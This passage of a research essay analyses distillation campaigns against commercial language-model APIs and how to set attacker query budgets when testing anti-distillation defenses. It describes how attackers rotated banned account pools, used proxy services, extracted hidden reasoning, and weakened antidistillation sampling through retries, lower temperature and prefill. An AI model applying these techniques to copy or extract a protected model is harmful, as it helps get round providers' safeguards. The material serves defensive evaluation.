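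SenseTime's case doesn't fit the usual picture of an attacker, because a company that buys transcripts can train on a teacher's outputs without calling the API. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the market for these transcripts. Proxy services give professors, students, developers and hobbyists in China access to Claude, sometimes at 70 to 90% below the official price. They can afford this partly because they sell logs of users' requests and Claude's replies to model makers. A buyer of logs can't choose the prompts or retry a bad reply. But the prompts come from ordinary users, so if a provider alters replies only when requests look like distillation, most of the logged replies may be unaltered.

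### How hard each account works

Dividing exchanges by accounts gives a rough idea of how much traffic a provider sees from each account. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot's relay of customer requests used a network of 5,380 accounts. If all took part, each sent fewer than six requests a day, about as many as a casual user.

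This matters for defenses that alter replies only for flagged customers, such as Ngo and Chattopadhyay's stylistic corruption. A detector that looks for bursts of queries might have caught Alibaba's accounts at their peak, but it would probably have missed Moonshot's. Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and repetitive prompts, and tries to trace them to one organization before acting. An evaluator who assumes the provider flags every call should therefore say which kind of campaign the assumption is meant to fit.

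Bans don't necessarily end a campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Zhipu wanted to copy hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but eventually gave up because the safeguards degraded its results. It then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, where its employees considered the safeguards weaker. So a successful defense may send the attacker to a different teacher, which still benefits the provider but may leave the attacker with a similar student.

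### Alibaba in June and in September

The figure of 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba needs care because Anthropic had published a much smaller one three months earlier. Anthropic's letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren put the campaign at over 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, according to a wire report carried by Euronext. The letter identified software engineering and agentic reasoning as the campaign's targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The September report doesn't mention the June figure.

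The two periods overlap by 36 days, so adding the figures would probably count millions of exchanges twice. Both figures can be correct. If the September total includes all 28.8 million, about 122 million remain for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July. That is an average of 2.2 million a day, which is below the reported peak but more than three times the daily average for the period in the letter. Anthropic may have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba by September, in which case the increase was smaller.

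The account numbers are harder to reconcile. Uren gives the June letter's figure as more than 25,000 accounts, while the wire report gives almost 25,000. In September, Anthropic described the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second pool of unstated size, with about 3,500 accounts in use at the peak. The second pool may have been much larger, or Anthropic may have changed how it counted accounts. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one account can belong to several campaigns. Until Anthropic explains the difference, its account figures should be treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

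### What the government advisory adds

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, which does not appear in Anthropic's reports. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, which is too vague to check against Anthropic's counts.

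In the advisory, the agencies say that the companies distilled variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often several at once, and tried to take the best abilities of each. Experiments nearly always use a single teacher. An attacker with four teachers can compare their answers to the same question and drop the one that disagrees, which could help it spot wrong answers that one provider had planted. The agencies also list more abilities than Anthropic does. DeepSeek wanted legal work and several kinds of writing as well as agentic functions, and Alibaba wanted customer-service dialogue and image creation.

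The agencies describe access through official APIs, cloud providers that host the models, services that bundle many models behind one interface, and the proxy services. Companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. If a provider blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. These practices make a hard cap on $Q$ difficult to enforce.

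For testing defenses, the most important claim is that the companies used "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures." If that is right, the passive attacker in most experiments is a poor model of these companies. Anthropic's September report describes a case that supports this. One company sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the company then built a larger campaign on the techniques that had worked. The agencies still recommend altering replies to suspected distillers, so they apparently expect this to work despite the checks.

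Some details in the advisory don't make sense. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve named models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they came out in August and September 2025. R1 was first released in January 2025, before any Claude model on the list. The data could have gone into later versions of R1 and V3, but then the advisory's dates for the distillation are wrong. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI lets anyone download it for free.

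The agencies and Anthropic also differ on Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on significant data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Claude Opus models but not Fable, and Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The attempt on Fable that it describes was Zhipu's. The agencies may know something that Anthropic left out, but the length of the advisory's lists doesn't prove they are accurate.

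### The dispute over the accusations

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) quote a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called the advisory groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson also said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. The ministry had responded similarly to the accusations about Kimi K3. CSET notes in the introduction to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries.

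The ministry is right that distillation is common and often legitimate, but that doesn't answer the charge of using thousands of fake accounts. None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the June letter.

Some skepticism comes from outside the Chinese government. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the White House soon accused the company of large-scale distillation. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s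 Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

On 30 September, OpenAI accused people it linked to Moonshot of involvement in a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. That averages four requests per account, and the total is about a thousandth of Anthropic's February total. The requests may show what the group was trying to get, but not how much it got or whether any of it went into Kimi K3.

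Anthropic's accusations rest on more evidence than that. In February the company said it had matched IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other firms that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with its public product plans. These methods are sensible, but outsiders can't check the evidence because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. Proxy services also deliberately mix distillers' traffic with that of unrelated customers, so some ordinary users may have been counted in the totals.

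Anthropic also has reasons to make the problem look large. According to RANE (2026), it used the June letter to ask Congress for tighter export controls on computing power and for clearer antitrust rules that would let American companies share information about such attacks. But it also had a commercial motive to keep quiet, because investors would not be pleased to learn that a rival can copy its main product through the API. Osmonbekov (2026) connected the Alibaba dispute with Anthropic's planned public offering and the question of whether a leading AI company can defend its advantage.

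The exact totals are therefore less certain than the general picture. Large companies very likely make millions of calls to competitors' models and target their coding, tool use and reasoning. Three American companies and three agencies report this, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data. Alibaba's reported total of 151 million calls is much less certain, and the true number could be, say, 80 million.

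### Do more exchanges make a better student?

The published totals don't show how much the students improved. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no numbers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry as a whole.

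Academic experiments suggest that the volume of training examples is a poor guide to how much a distilled model improves. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Gemini model answer each one with its reasoning. They selected 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on them. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 26.7% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, which is only one more correct answer on the 30-question exam. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave 36.7%. This suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than their number, although the difference between the selected and random sets was only four questions.

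The starting model probably already knew most of the mathematics, and the examples taught it to reason at greater length. Teaching a skill that the student mostly lacks should take more data. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. The models picked up ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters, but they closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. So a large company that wants broad ability has good reason to collect far more than 1,000 examples, even if many of its exchanges add little.

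### The small attacker

The same experiments show what a research group or start-up could do. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues made about 59,000 calls. At its peak rate, Alibaba would have made that many in half an hour. Training on the final 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on sixteen high-end graphics processors, equivalent to about seven hours on one, which a start-up could easily afford.

Small projects have also worked for programming. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) trained an open 32-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 successful runs in which another model, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved programming tasks. The student then solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The number of examples understates the number of calls, because each run takes many. If each run took 30 calls, the successful ones alone came to 150,000 exchanges, as many as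 Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. An academic project can therefore look like a small industrial campaign when judged only by the number of calls.

No public disclosure describes a small attacker, but that is weak evidence that none exist. Providers look for huge volumes of repetitive requests from coordinated accounts, so a few thousand prompts from one paying customer wouldn't stand out. The right-hand column below is therefore based on published research and guesses about how a small company would behave.

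| | Large company | Research group or start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the teacher | Hundreds of thousands to over 100 million | Thousands to perhaps a few hundred thousand |
| Source of prompts | Its own users, bought logs, tasks the teacher writes | Public datasets, or a few thousand questions from its own field |
| Goal | Coding, tool use and reasoning for a general product | Usually one skill |
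| Teachers | Several, including new models within a day of release | Usually one |
| Checking and cleaning | Has a teacher grade and clean replies at scale | Answer keys, test programs, small open models |
| If the provider blocks it | Moves to other accounts or another teacher | Probably switches to an open model or gives up |

The smaller attacker may be no easier to defend against, because it needs so few good examples that a defense has to spoil most of what it collects. If 1,000 well-chosen replies are enough and the attacker has collected 59,000, fewer than 2% need to stay usable, provided it can identify them. Altering replies could hurt the attacker more when its prompts are scarce, for instance a few thousand questions about a specialized area of law. It then has few replies to spare and probably no answer key for checking them.

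## Setting the number of queries and prompts

Defense experiments usually give the attacker a few thousand calls, while the largest campaign Anthropic has reported involved over 151 million exchanges. An evaluator can set the number of calls based on the size of a benchmark, what a legitimate user would spend to get correct answers, or an estimate of how much the attacker could spend before another way of gaining the ability became cheaper.

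### Using the size of a benchmark

Most evaluators base the number of queries on the dataset they use. Jiang used 10,000 prompts with one call each. Libon and colleagues fixed $D$ at 5,231, which is 70% of the GSM8K training problems, because Savani and colleagues had used that share. Reusing the same data makes results comparable across papers, and the problems come with an answer key. It also keeps experiments small, which helps because every new setting of the defense requires training another student. The scale is plausible for a small attacker too, since Jiang points out that a few thousand API queries cost only tens of dollars.

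But the size of GSM8K reflects how many problems its creators wrote, which has nothing to do with attackers. The usual choice of one call per problem is even harder to justify, because people who distill openly often collect several answers to each problem. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) found that collecting 16 answers to each question was an effective way to enlarge a training set, and that the larger set improved students considerably. Its final dataset has 1.2 million examples.

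*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes a more selective approach. The researchers wanted a correct solution to each of 1,373 problems. Four tries were enough for 92% of them. They retried the rest, with up to 64 tries in a single round, and ended with solutions to 1,363. Each problem got at least four tries, so $Q$ was at least four times $D$.

$D$ does not have to be small either. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected verified answers from three teachers on a shared set of 1.89 million prompts. These projects all used open teachers, which anyone can run without a provider's permission, so extra calls carried no risk of a ban. An attacker using a commercial API has more reason to limit calls, but no reason to stop at exactly one per prompt.

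### What more queries did to antidistillation sampling

Libon and colleagues tested how much the second budget matters. They kept the 5,231 prompts and gave the attacker 1, 1.5, 2, 3 or 4 times as many calls, up to 20,924. Whenever an answer was wrong, the attacker asked again, up to two more times. If calls remained after the last prompt, it started again from the first. It also deleted repeated text from every reply before training.

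Libon and colleagues tested five strengths of ADS, from $\lambda = 0.0553$ to $0.107$, at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of problems. For comparison, they trained students on replies from ordinary temperature sampling. Raising the temperature hardly affects the student in this range, so these students are a reasonable stand-in for undefended ones.

At the three weakest strengths, a budget of $2D$ or more almost fully restored the student's accuracy. More calls also helped at the two stronger settings, but $2D$ wasn't enough there. At the strongest settings, outside the 70% range, extra calls made almost no difference because retries rarely produced a correct or clean reply. A defense that strong would also drive away customers.

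Retrying helped only when the attacker had more queries than prompts ($Q > D$). With $Q = D$, each retry leaves another prompt unasked, and students did about as well with no retries as with up to three per prompt. At larger budgets, allowing one retry worked about as well as allowing two. Most wrong answers that could be fixed were fixed within the first two retries.

Libon and colleagues overstate the effect of $Q$ a little when they attribute to it alone the whole difference between a 40% loss of student accuracy and a loss of a few percent. The 40% comes from an attacker that trained on the replies without cleaning them. The attackers in the budget experiment all deleted repeated text, which recovered much of the lost accuracy even at $Q = D$. A fair test of the effect of $Q$ compares only attackers that clean their data. In that comparison, the gain from extra calls is smaller, but still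 large enough to undo the defense at its weaker settings.

The result also depends on the randomness of ADS. Jiang's teacher ran at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token, so repeating a question would normally return the same answer. A provider could similarly make its alterations depend only on the prompt, so that repeating a question returns the same altered reply. The attacker would then have to reword the question, so an evaluator should test rewording before concluding that retries don't work.

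### Matching what a legitimate user would spend

The multiples in that experiment are still arbitrary. Libon and colleagues therefore propose a matched-utility budget, which derives $Q$ from the damage the defense does to ordinary customers. If a defense makes the teacher wrong more often, a customer who needs a correct answer has to ask again. A test shouldn't assume that the attacker is less persistent than that customer.

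Suppose the teacher answers prompt $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$ on each try, independently of earlier tries. The chance that the first correct answer comes on try $k$ is $(1-p_i)^{k-1}p_i$, so the expected number of tries is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,(1-p_i)^{k-1}p_i = \frac{1}{p_i}$$

and the budget for all the prompts is

$$Q_{\text{matched}} = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{1}{p_i}$$

The teacher's average accuracy isn't enough to calculate this. If every prompt has a 0.70 chance of a correct answer, each takes 1.43 calls on average, or about 7,470 calls for 5,231 prompts. If half the prompts have a 0.95 chance and half have 0.45, the average accuracy is still 0.70, but the average number of calls is

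$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.95}+\frac{1}{0.45}\right) \approx 1.64$$

which brings the total to about 8,570. Hard prompts cost more extra calls than easy ones save, so 1 divided by the average accuracy is always the minimum. An evaluator has to estimate $p_i$ prompt by prompt, by asking each question several times.

A prompt that the teacher never gets right makes the sum infinite. Libon and colleagues stopped after 16 attempts and averaged over the prompts solved by then, which were more than 90% of the total in the range they focused on. They correctly describe the resulting budget as an underestimate, and it could be a large one. Suppose the solved prompts took an average of 1.5 calls each and 10% of prompts remained unsolved. Averaging over only the solved prompts gives a budget of $1.5D$. Including the 16 failed calls on each unsolved prompt gives $(0.9 \times 1.5 + 0.1 \times 16)D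 = 2.95D$.

Whether those calls belong in the budget depends on what a real customer would do, and few people would ask the same question 16 times. A more practical version sets a limit of $K$ tries, after which the customer gives up. The expected number of calls for one prompt is then

$$\frac{1-(1-p_i)^K}{p_i}$$

which approaches $K$ as $p_i$ approaches zero. The evaluator should report $K$ and the share of prompts left unsolved.

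Using their own estimate, Libon and colleagues found that the student recovered nearly all of its accuracy at the stronger settings in the 70% range. They interpolated this result from the fixed budgets instead of training new students at the matched budget, so it is less certain than the results for $2D$ or $4D$. The same budget made almost no difference under temperature sampling, which suggests that the retries were undoing damage from ADS rather than improving the training data in general.

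The matched-utility budget is a good minimum for defenses like ADS that lower the teacher's accuracy. It also discourages a provider from making a defense look strong by turning it up, because a stronger defense makes customers retry more and so gives the attacker a larger budget. But it has some gaps:

- It requires a way to check answers, such as GSM8K's answer key. A customer with a real problem usually doesn't know the answer, and may accept a wrong one instead of asking again. A programmer with a set of tests is closer to the assumed user.
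- It says little about defenses that leave the answers correct and spoil only the reasoning. If accuracy doesn't fall, the formula gives hardly any retries, although the attacker may want several replies to choose from.
- It doesn't fit defenses that alter replies only for suspected distillers. Ordinary customers then have no extra retries to match.
- It gives the ratio of $Q$ to $D$, but not $D$ itself. No ordinary customer has 5,231 school mathematics problems to solve.

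### What the calls cost

To estimate what an attacker could afford, an evaluator needs the price of a call. Providers charge separately for input and output tokens. Many also charge less for text that they have recently processed and stored in a cache, such as the earlier part of a conversation. The total cost in dollars is

$$C = Q \cdot \frac{n_{\text{in}}c_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{cache}}c_{\text{cache}} + n_{\text{out}}c_{\text{out}}}{10^6}$$

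where each $n$ is an average number of tokens per call and each $c$ is a price per million tokens. The output count should include everything the provider bills for, whether or not the customer gets to see it.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Reading cached text costs $0.20 per million tokens, and storing new text in the cache costs $5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the most capable model on general sale at twice the input and output prices, $8 and $40.

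The number of tokens varies even more than the price. A solution to a GSM8K problem might take 300 tokens. Long reasoning takes far more. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) gives averages of 5,058 to 10,038 tokens per example for three small distillation datasets, with the lowest average for the 1,000 examples that Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues selected for *s1*. For the Chinese campaigns, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, but notes that estimates will vary.

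The table estimates several attackers' costs at Opus 5.5 prices. The first two rows assume 100 input tokens per problem, and the third assumes 200. The third row also assumes that all 59,000 questions collected for *s1* needed replies as long as those to the selected questions, which probably overstates the cost.

| Attacker | Calls | Tokens per call | Cost per call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
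| GSM8K test, $Q = D$ | 5,231 | 300 output | $0.0064 | $33 |
| GSM8K test, $Q = 4D$ | 20,924 | 300 output | $0.0064 | $134 |
| Small attacker, long reasoning | 59,000 | 5,058 output | $0.10 | $6,000 |
| Large attacker, coding agent | 151 million | 8,000 cached, 1,000 new input, 1,000 output | $0.027 | $4 million |
| Large attacker, very long replies | 151 million | 25,000 output | $0.50 | $76 million |

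At these prices, going from one call per prompt ($Q = D$) to four ($Q = 4D$) adds about $100. That wouldn't stop anybody who can afford to train a student, so a test that limits the attacker to one call per prompt needs a reason other than cost.

The small attacker could pay about $3,000 instead of $6,000, because Anthropic charges half price for batches of requests that don't need an immediate reply. This discount is less useful for coding agents, since each step has to wait for the one before it. Uren reports proxy discounts of 70 to 90%, which would lower the costs in the last two rows to between $400,000 and $23 million.

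A defense can also increase what the attacker pays. Under ADS, the teacher sometimes repeats nonsense until it reaches the length limit. If this turned a 300-token solution into 4,000 tokens, the response would cost about 13 times as much. But the provider would have to charge its customers for such responses too.

### The attacker's next-best alternative

Libon and colleagues recommend setting both budgets by what the attacker could afford relative to its next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch. Training a frontier model from scratch would cost so much that this alternative puts almost no limit on $Q$. For a single skill, though, the attacker usually has cheaper options, and the cheapest one that works sets the limit.

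It could hire people to write the training examples. Suppose a company needs 1,000 worked solutions and experts would charge $50 for each, or $50,000 in total. Long replies from the teacher cost about $0.10, so the same money would buy 500,000 calls, or 500 tries at each solution. A defense would have to leave fewer than one usable reply in 500 before hiring experts became the better deal. In general, if the attacker needs $N$ usable replies, a share $s$ of replies is usable, and the alternative costs $A$, distillation stops being worthwhile when

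$$\frac{N c}{s} > A$$

where $c$ is the cost of a call, including any cost of checking the reply. This calculation assumes that the attacker can recognize a usable reply cheaply. If an expert had to spend ten minutes on each one, checking would cost far more than the calls.

Prompts have a price too. If a new prompt costs $w$, the attacker's two budgets have to satisfy

$$wD + cQ \le A$$

A specialized legal question might cost $20 to write, the price of 200 API calls. With $50,000, a company could buy 2,000 such questions and 100,000 calls, or 50 calls per question, and would probably retry each question many times. A company like Xiaomi, which took its prompts from its own users, pays almost nothing for a new prompt, so it can move on to another one instead of retrying.

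The alternative may even be free. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the strongest open-weight models remove the need for the Claude or GPT APIs in some cases, and may be easier to distill from. If an open teacher is good enough, the attacker has no reason to pay for a defended API. A defense then protects only the abilities in which the commercial teacher is ahead, so those are the ones worth testing, and they are unlikely to include school mathematics.

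Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing access to American models would set some Chinese labs back only temporarily. It predicts that independent companies would suffer the most, because large technology companies have valuable data of their own and Chinese suppliers would meet the demand for more. If this is right, a big company may give up on a defended API sooner than a start-up, even though it could afford many more calls.

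This method's weakness is that outsiders don't know $A$, which also changes whenever a new open model comes out. An evaluator should therefore try a low and a high estimate, and may reach the same verdict with both. If the student's accuracy stops rising at $4D$ however the attacker uses its calls, it doesn't matter whether the attacker's limit is $40D$ or $400D$.

### How account limits turn into a total budget

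Providers also limit each customer's usage, so money isn't the only constraint. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes caps on monthly spending and on requests and tokens per minute. These caps apply to an organization, so creating more keys within it doesn't raise them. The monthly spending cap is $500 in the Start tier, $1,000 in the Build tier and $200,000 in the Scale tier. Larger customers can negotiate their own terms.

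The tightest of these limits determines how many calls one account can make. For an attacker with several accounts, the monthly total is

$$Q_{\text{month}} = \sum_{a}\min\left(r_a T,\ \frac{o_a T}{n_{\text{out}}},\ \frac{B_a}{c}\right)$$

where $r_a$ is account $a$'s limit on requests per minute, $o_a$ its limit on output tokens per minute, $B_a$ its spending cap, and $T$ the number of minutes in a month. Limits on input tokens would add another term, which matters for prompts with long documents.

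In the Start tier, Opus 5.5 allows 4,000 requests and 400,000 output tokens per minute. Over 30 days, the request limit would permit 173 million calls, and the token limit about 3.4 million replies of 5,058 tokens. Only the $500 spending cap matters here, because it buys about 4,900 such replies, or twice as many in batches. The usual benchmark budget happens to be close to 4,900 calls, so $Q = 5{,}231$ fairly represents a newcomer with one account who wants long reasoning. A single Scale account could make about 2 million such calls a month.

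Multiplying one account's budget by the number of accounts gives the budget of a coordinated campaign if every account has the same limits, but limits often differ. New organizations may start in an Evaluation tier, with lower limits that rise as they build a history. Anthropic says that proxy services often use API keys stolen from legitimate customers, whose limits may be much higher. A proxy service also divides its accounts among several buyers, so one company can't count on their full capacity.

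Alibaba's traffic peaked at roughly 850 exchanges per account per day. A month at that rate would cost about $680 per account at the coding-agent price in the table, and almost $13,000 at the price for very long replies. Both amounts exceed the current cap for the Start tier. If similar caps applied at the time, many of the accounts were probably on higher tiers or used another route, such as a cloud service.

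Bans limit how long an account lasts. If an attacker replaces accounts at a steady rate, the number in use equals the number it opens per day multiplied by their average lifetime in days. With 100 new accounts a day, a seven-day lifetime and 850 calls per account per day, the attacker can make 595,000 calls a day. If the provider catches accounts in half the time, this total falls by half, or by more if new accounts start with low limits. An evaluator working for a provider can take these figures from the provider's records, but an outside evaluator has to guess them and should state that they are guesses.

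### Turning exchanges into prompts

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 29,000 times the 5,231 calls in the standard GSM8K test and more than 7,000 times the largest budget that Libon and colleagues tried. This campaign total is an estimate of $Q$, and using it for $D$ as well would be a serious mistake.

Attackers reuse prompts. In its February disclosure, Anthropic described variations of a single prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Other exchanges collected nothing new, including 770,609 that Zhipu used over ten days in June to clean up reasoning it had already captured. Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered Claude's reasoning by replaying an earlier reply in a new session, so each training example obtained this way took at least two exchanges.

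Developing the method also uses calls. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find their recipe, with 31,600 examples in each. They surely reused many answers, but getting new ones for every experiment would have taken over 30 million calls before they began on the final dataset. A company tuning its own recipe on a commercial teacher could also make many calls this way.

A rough conversion from exchanges $E$ to distinct prompts or tasks is

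$$D \approx \frac{fE}{s\,r}$$

where $f$ is the share of exchanges that collect new replies, $s$ is the number of exchanges in one attempt at a task, and $r$ is the number of attempts per task. Suppose half of Alibaba's exchanges collected new material, an attempt took 30 steps, and Alibaba made four attempts at each task. The campaign then covered about 630,000 tasks. With a quarter of the exchanges, 100 steps and eight attempts, the figure is 47,000. If nearly all the exchanges were single questions that Alibaba asked once, it is over 100 million. Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would narrow this down.

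For a test with one-reply problems, the relevant part of the campaign to imitate is $r$, which corresponds to $Q/D$. No public report gives its value, so the evaluator has to try several. Ratios of 1, 2 and 4 would cover the range in which Libon and colleagues saw large changes, and 16 would match the number of answers per question that Guha and colleagues found useful. On GSM8K with short replies, even a ratio of 16 would cost only about $540 at Opus 5.5 prices, excluding the cost of training the students.

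Evaluators also need to vary $D$, which Libon and colleagues didn't do. They say that this would take another dataset or a way to write more GSM8K-like problems. That is true for raising $D$, but an evaluator can lower it by leaving problems out. Running the same test with 500, 1,000 and 5,231 problems, each at several ratios of $Q$ to $D$, would show whether a defense that fails against an attacker with plenty of prompts still works against one with few.

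## Choosing the interface the attacker sees

How useful a call to the teacher is to an attacker depends on what the API lets the attacker set and what it returns. Most published tests use the simplest interface, in which the attacker sends a prompt and gets text. Of the evaluations that Libon and colleagues reviewed, only one, by Fang and colleagues, also gave the attacker token probabilities. Some commercial APIs give the caller much more control than the simplest interface does, and several hide the reasoning that most of the tested defenses alter.

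### What the caller can set

**System prompt.** A distiller can use the system prompt to get every reply in the same format, or to ask for full working in the answer. Asking for full working matters most when the API hides the reasoning, because the answer is then the main text left to train on. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, several current Claude models may refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning in the reply. But a student who asks for a worked solution to a mathematics problem is making a similar request for an innocent reason, so a provider can't refuse all such requests.

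**Sampling settings.** Temperature is especially important for ADS. The ADS formula divides the teacher's log-probabilities by the temperature $\tau$ but leaves the harm term $\lambda\Delta$ alone. Suppose the teacher finds one token twice as likely as another, and ADS adds 1 to the score of the less likely token. The odds of drawing the harmful token instead of the natural one are

$$\frac{e^{1}}{2^{1/\tau}}$$

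which is 1.36 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.68 at $\tau = 0.5$. A caller who can lower the temperature can therefore weaken the defense. The provider can prevent this by fixing the temperature or by raising $\lambda$ as $\tau$ falls. Libon and colleagues did not vary this setting under ADS, so an evaluator should test the lowest temperature that the API allows.

**Earlier turns.** In a longer conversation, the attacker can use another call to ask the teacher to correct a mistake or explain a step. Many APIs also have the caller send the whole conversation each time, so the caller can edit earlier messages. Tests with one question and one reply cover neither possibility.

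A model working as an agent makes tool calls, which ask the caller's software to run a command or open a file, and then continues from the results. These calls are valuable to a company that wants to copy agentic coding, and they are hard for a defense to spoil because one wrong file name can make the whole task fail, whereas a written solution can digress and still reach the right answer. A defense could still alter the text around the calls, but mathematics tests can't show whether that would be enough.

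### One word at the start of the reply

Libon and colleagues tested one input, prefill, by repeating their query-budget experiment on ADS with every reply made to begin with the word "First". This raised the student's accuracy by about 5 percentage points at every query budget, without extra calls. At the larger budgets, the student did almost as well as one trained on ordinary temperature sampling, at all five strengths of ADS. Without prefill, two calls per prompt had been enough for this only at the three weakest strengths.

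Their explanation is based on entropy, a measure of how undecided the teacher is about its next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_x p_T(x)\log p_T(x)$$

A small push from ADS can change the top token when several tokens are nearly tied and the entropy $H_t$ is high, but not when the teacher strongly prefers one token. Consistent with this, ADS changed the top token more often where entropy was high, and replies that began with "First" had lower entropy and fewer changed tokens. Those replies were also correct more often. At $\lambda = 0.126$, just beyond the 70% range, the teacher solved 93% of problems within 16 tries with prefill, but less than 90% without it.

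These measurements don't prove that lower entropy caused the improvement. Gibberish probably raises the teacher's entropy over the next token, so cleaner replies would have lower entropy even if something else had made them cleaner. Libon and colleagues also note that ADS often inserts stray words at the very start of a trace. Prefill fixes the text there, so the defense can't change it, which could explain part of the gain. A useful control would leave the first token undefended without prefilling it.

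If prefill weakens ADS by making the teacher more certain, clear instructions or a worked example in the prompt might have a similar effect, and removing prefill wouldn't help much. Libon and colleagues expect any input that lowers entropy to weaken ADS, but they tried only prefill.

The result comes from one defense, one dataset, one teacher and one starting word. "First" is a natural way to begin a worked solution in school mathematics, but it may do little for a legal question. The finding probably doesn't extend to defenses that rewrite the finished reply, because the rewriter can change the text no matter how it begins.

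### What happens to the reply on the way out

Safety filters hardly affect replies about school mathematics, but they may block the replies an attacker needs to copy a skill such as hacking. An evaluator testing such skills should leave the filters on. Some APIs label the replies that a filter has cut. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, the company's reference for developers, lists a content filter as one of the stop reasons returned with a reply, so an attacker could discard those replies automatically.

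Replies to ordinary problems rarely reach providers' own length limits. Most current Claude models can write 128,000 tokens in one reply, and DeepSeek's can write about 393,000. But a caller can set a lower limit, which reduces the extra cost when ADS sends the teacher into a loop. In the earlier example of a 4,000-token loop, a limit of 600 tokens would lower the cost from 13 times that of a normal reply to about twice, though it would also cut off some long solutions.

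Replacing full reasoning traces with summaries changes the test the most. The evaluations of ADS, DOGe and both rewriting methods used students trained on full traces, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't return, so these companies can't tell from the results how well the defenses would work behind their own APIs.

Combining a defense with summaries could also have unexpected effects. A different model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning. If a provider garbled the reasoning with ADS before summarizing it this way, the summarizer might leave out the gibberish, which would save the attacker from having to clean the data. It might also restate errors in clear prose, making them harder to spot. Libon and colleagues say they did not test this combination. An evaluator should train students on exactly what leaves the provider's servers, after every processing step. How much a student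 can learn from summaries depends partly on the training method.

Anthropic also reports that several companies have recovered hidden reasoning from deployed Claude models, so at least one attacker in the test should have some full traces.

### Token probabilities, then and now

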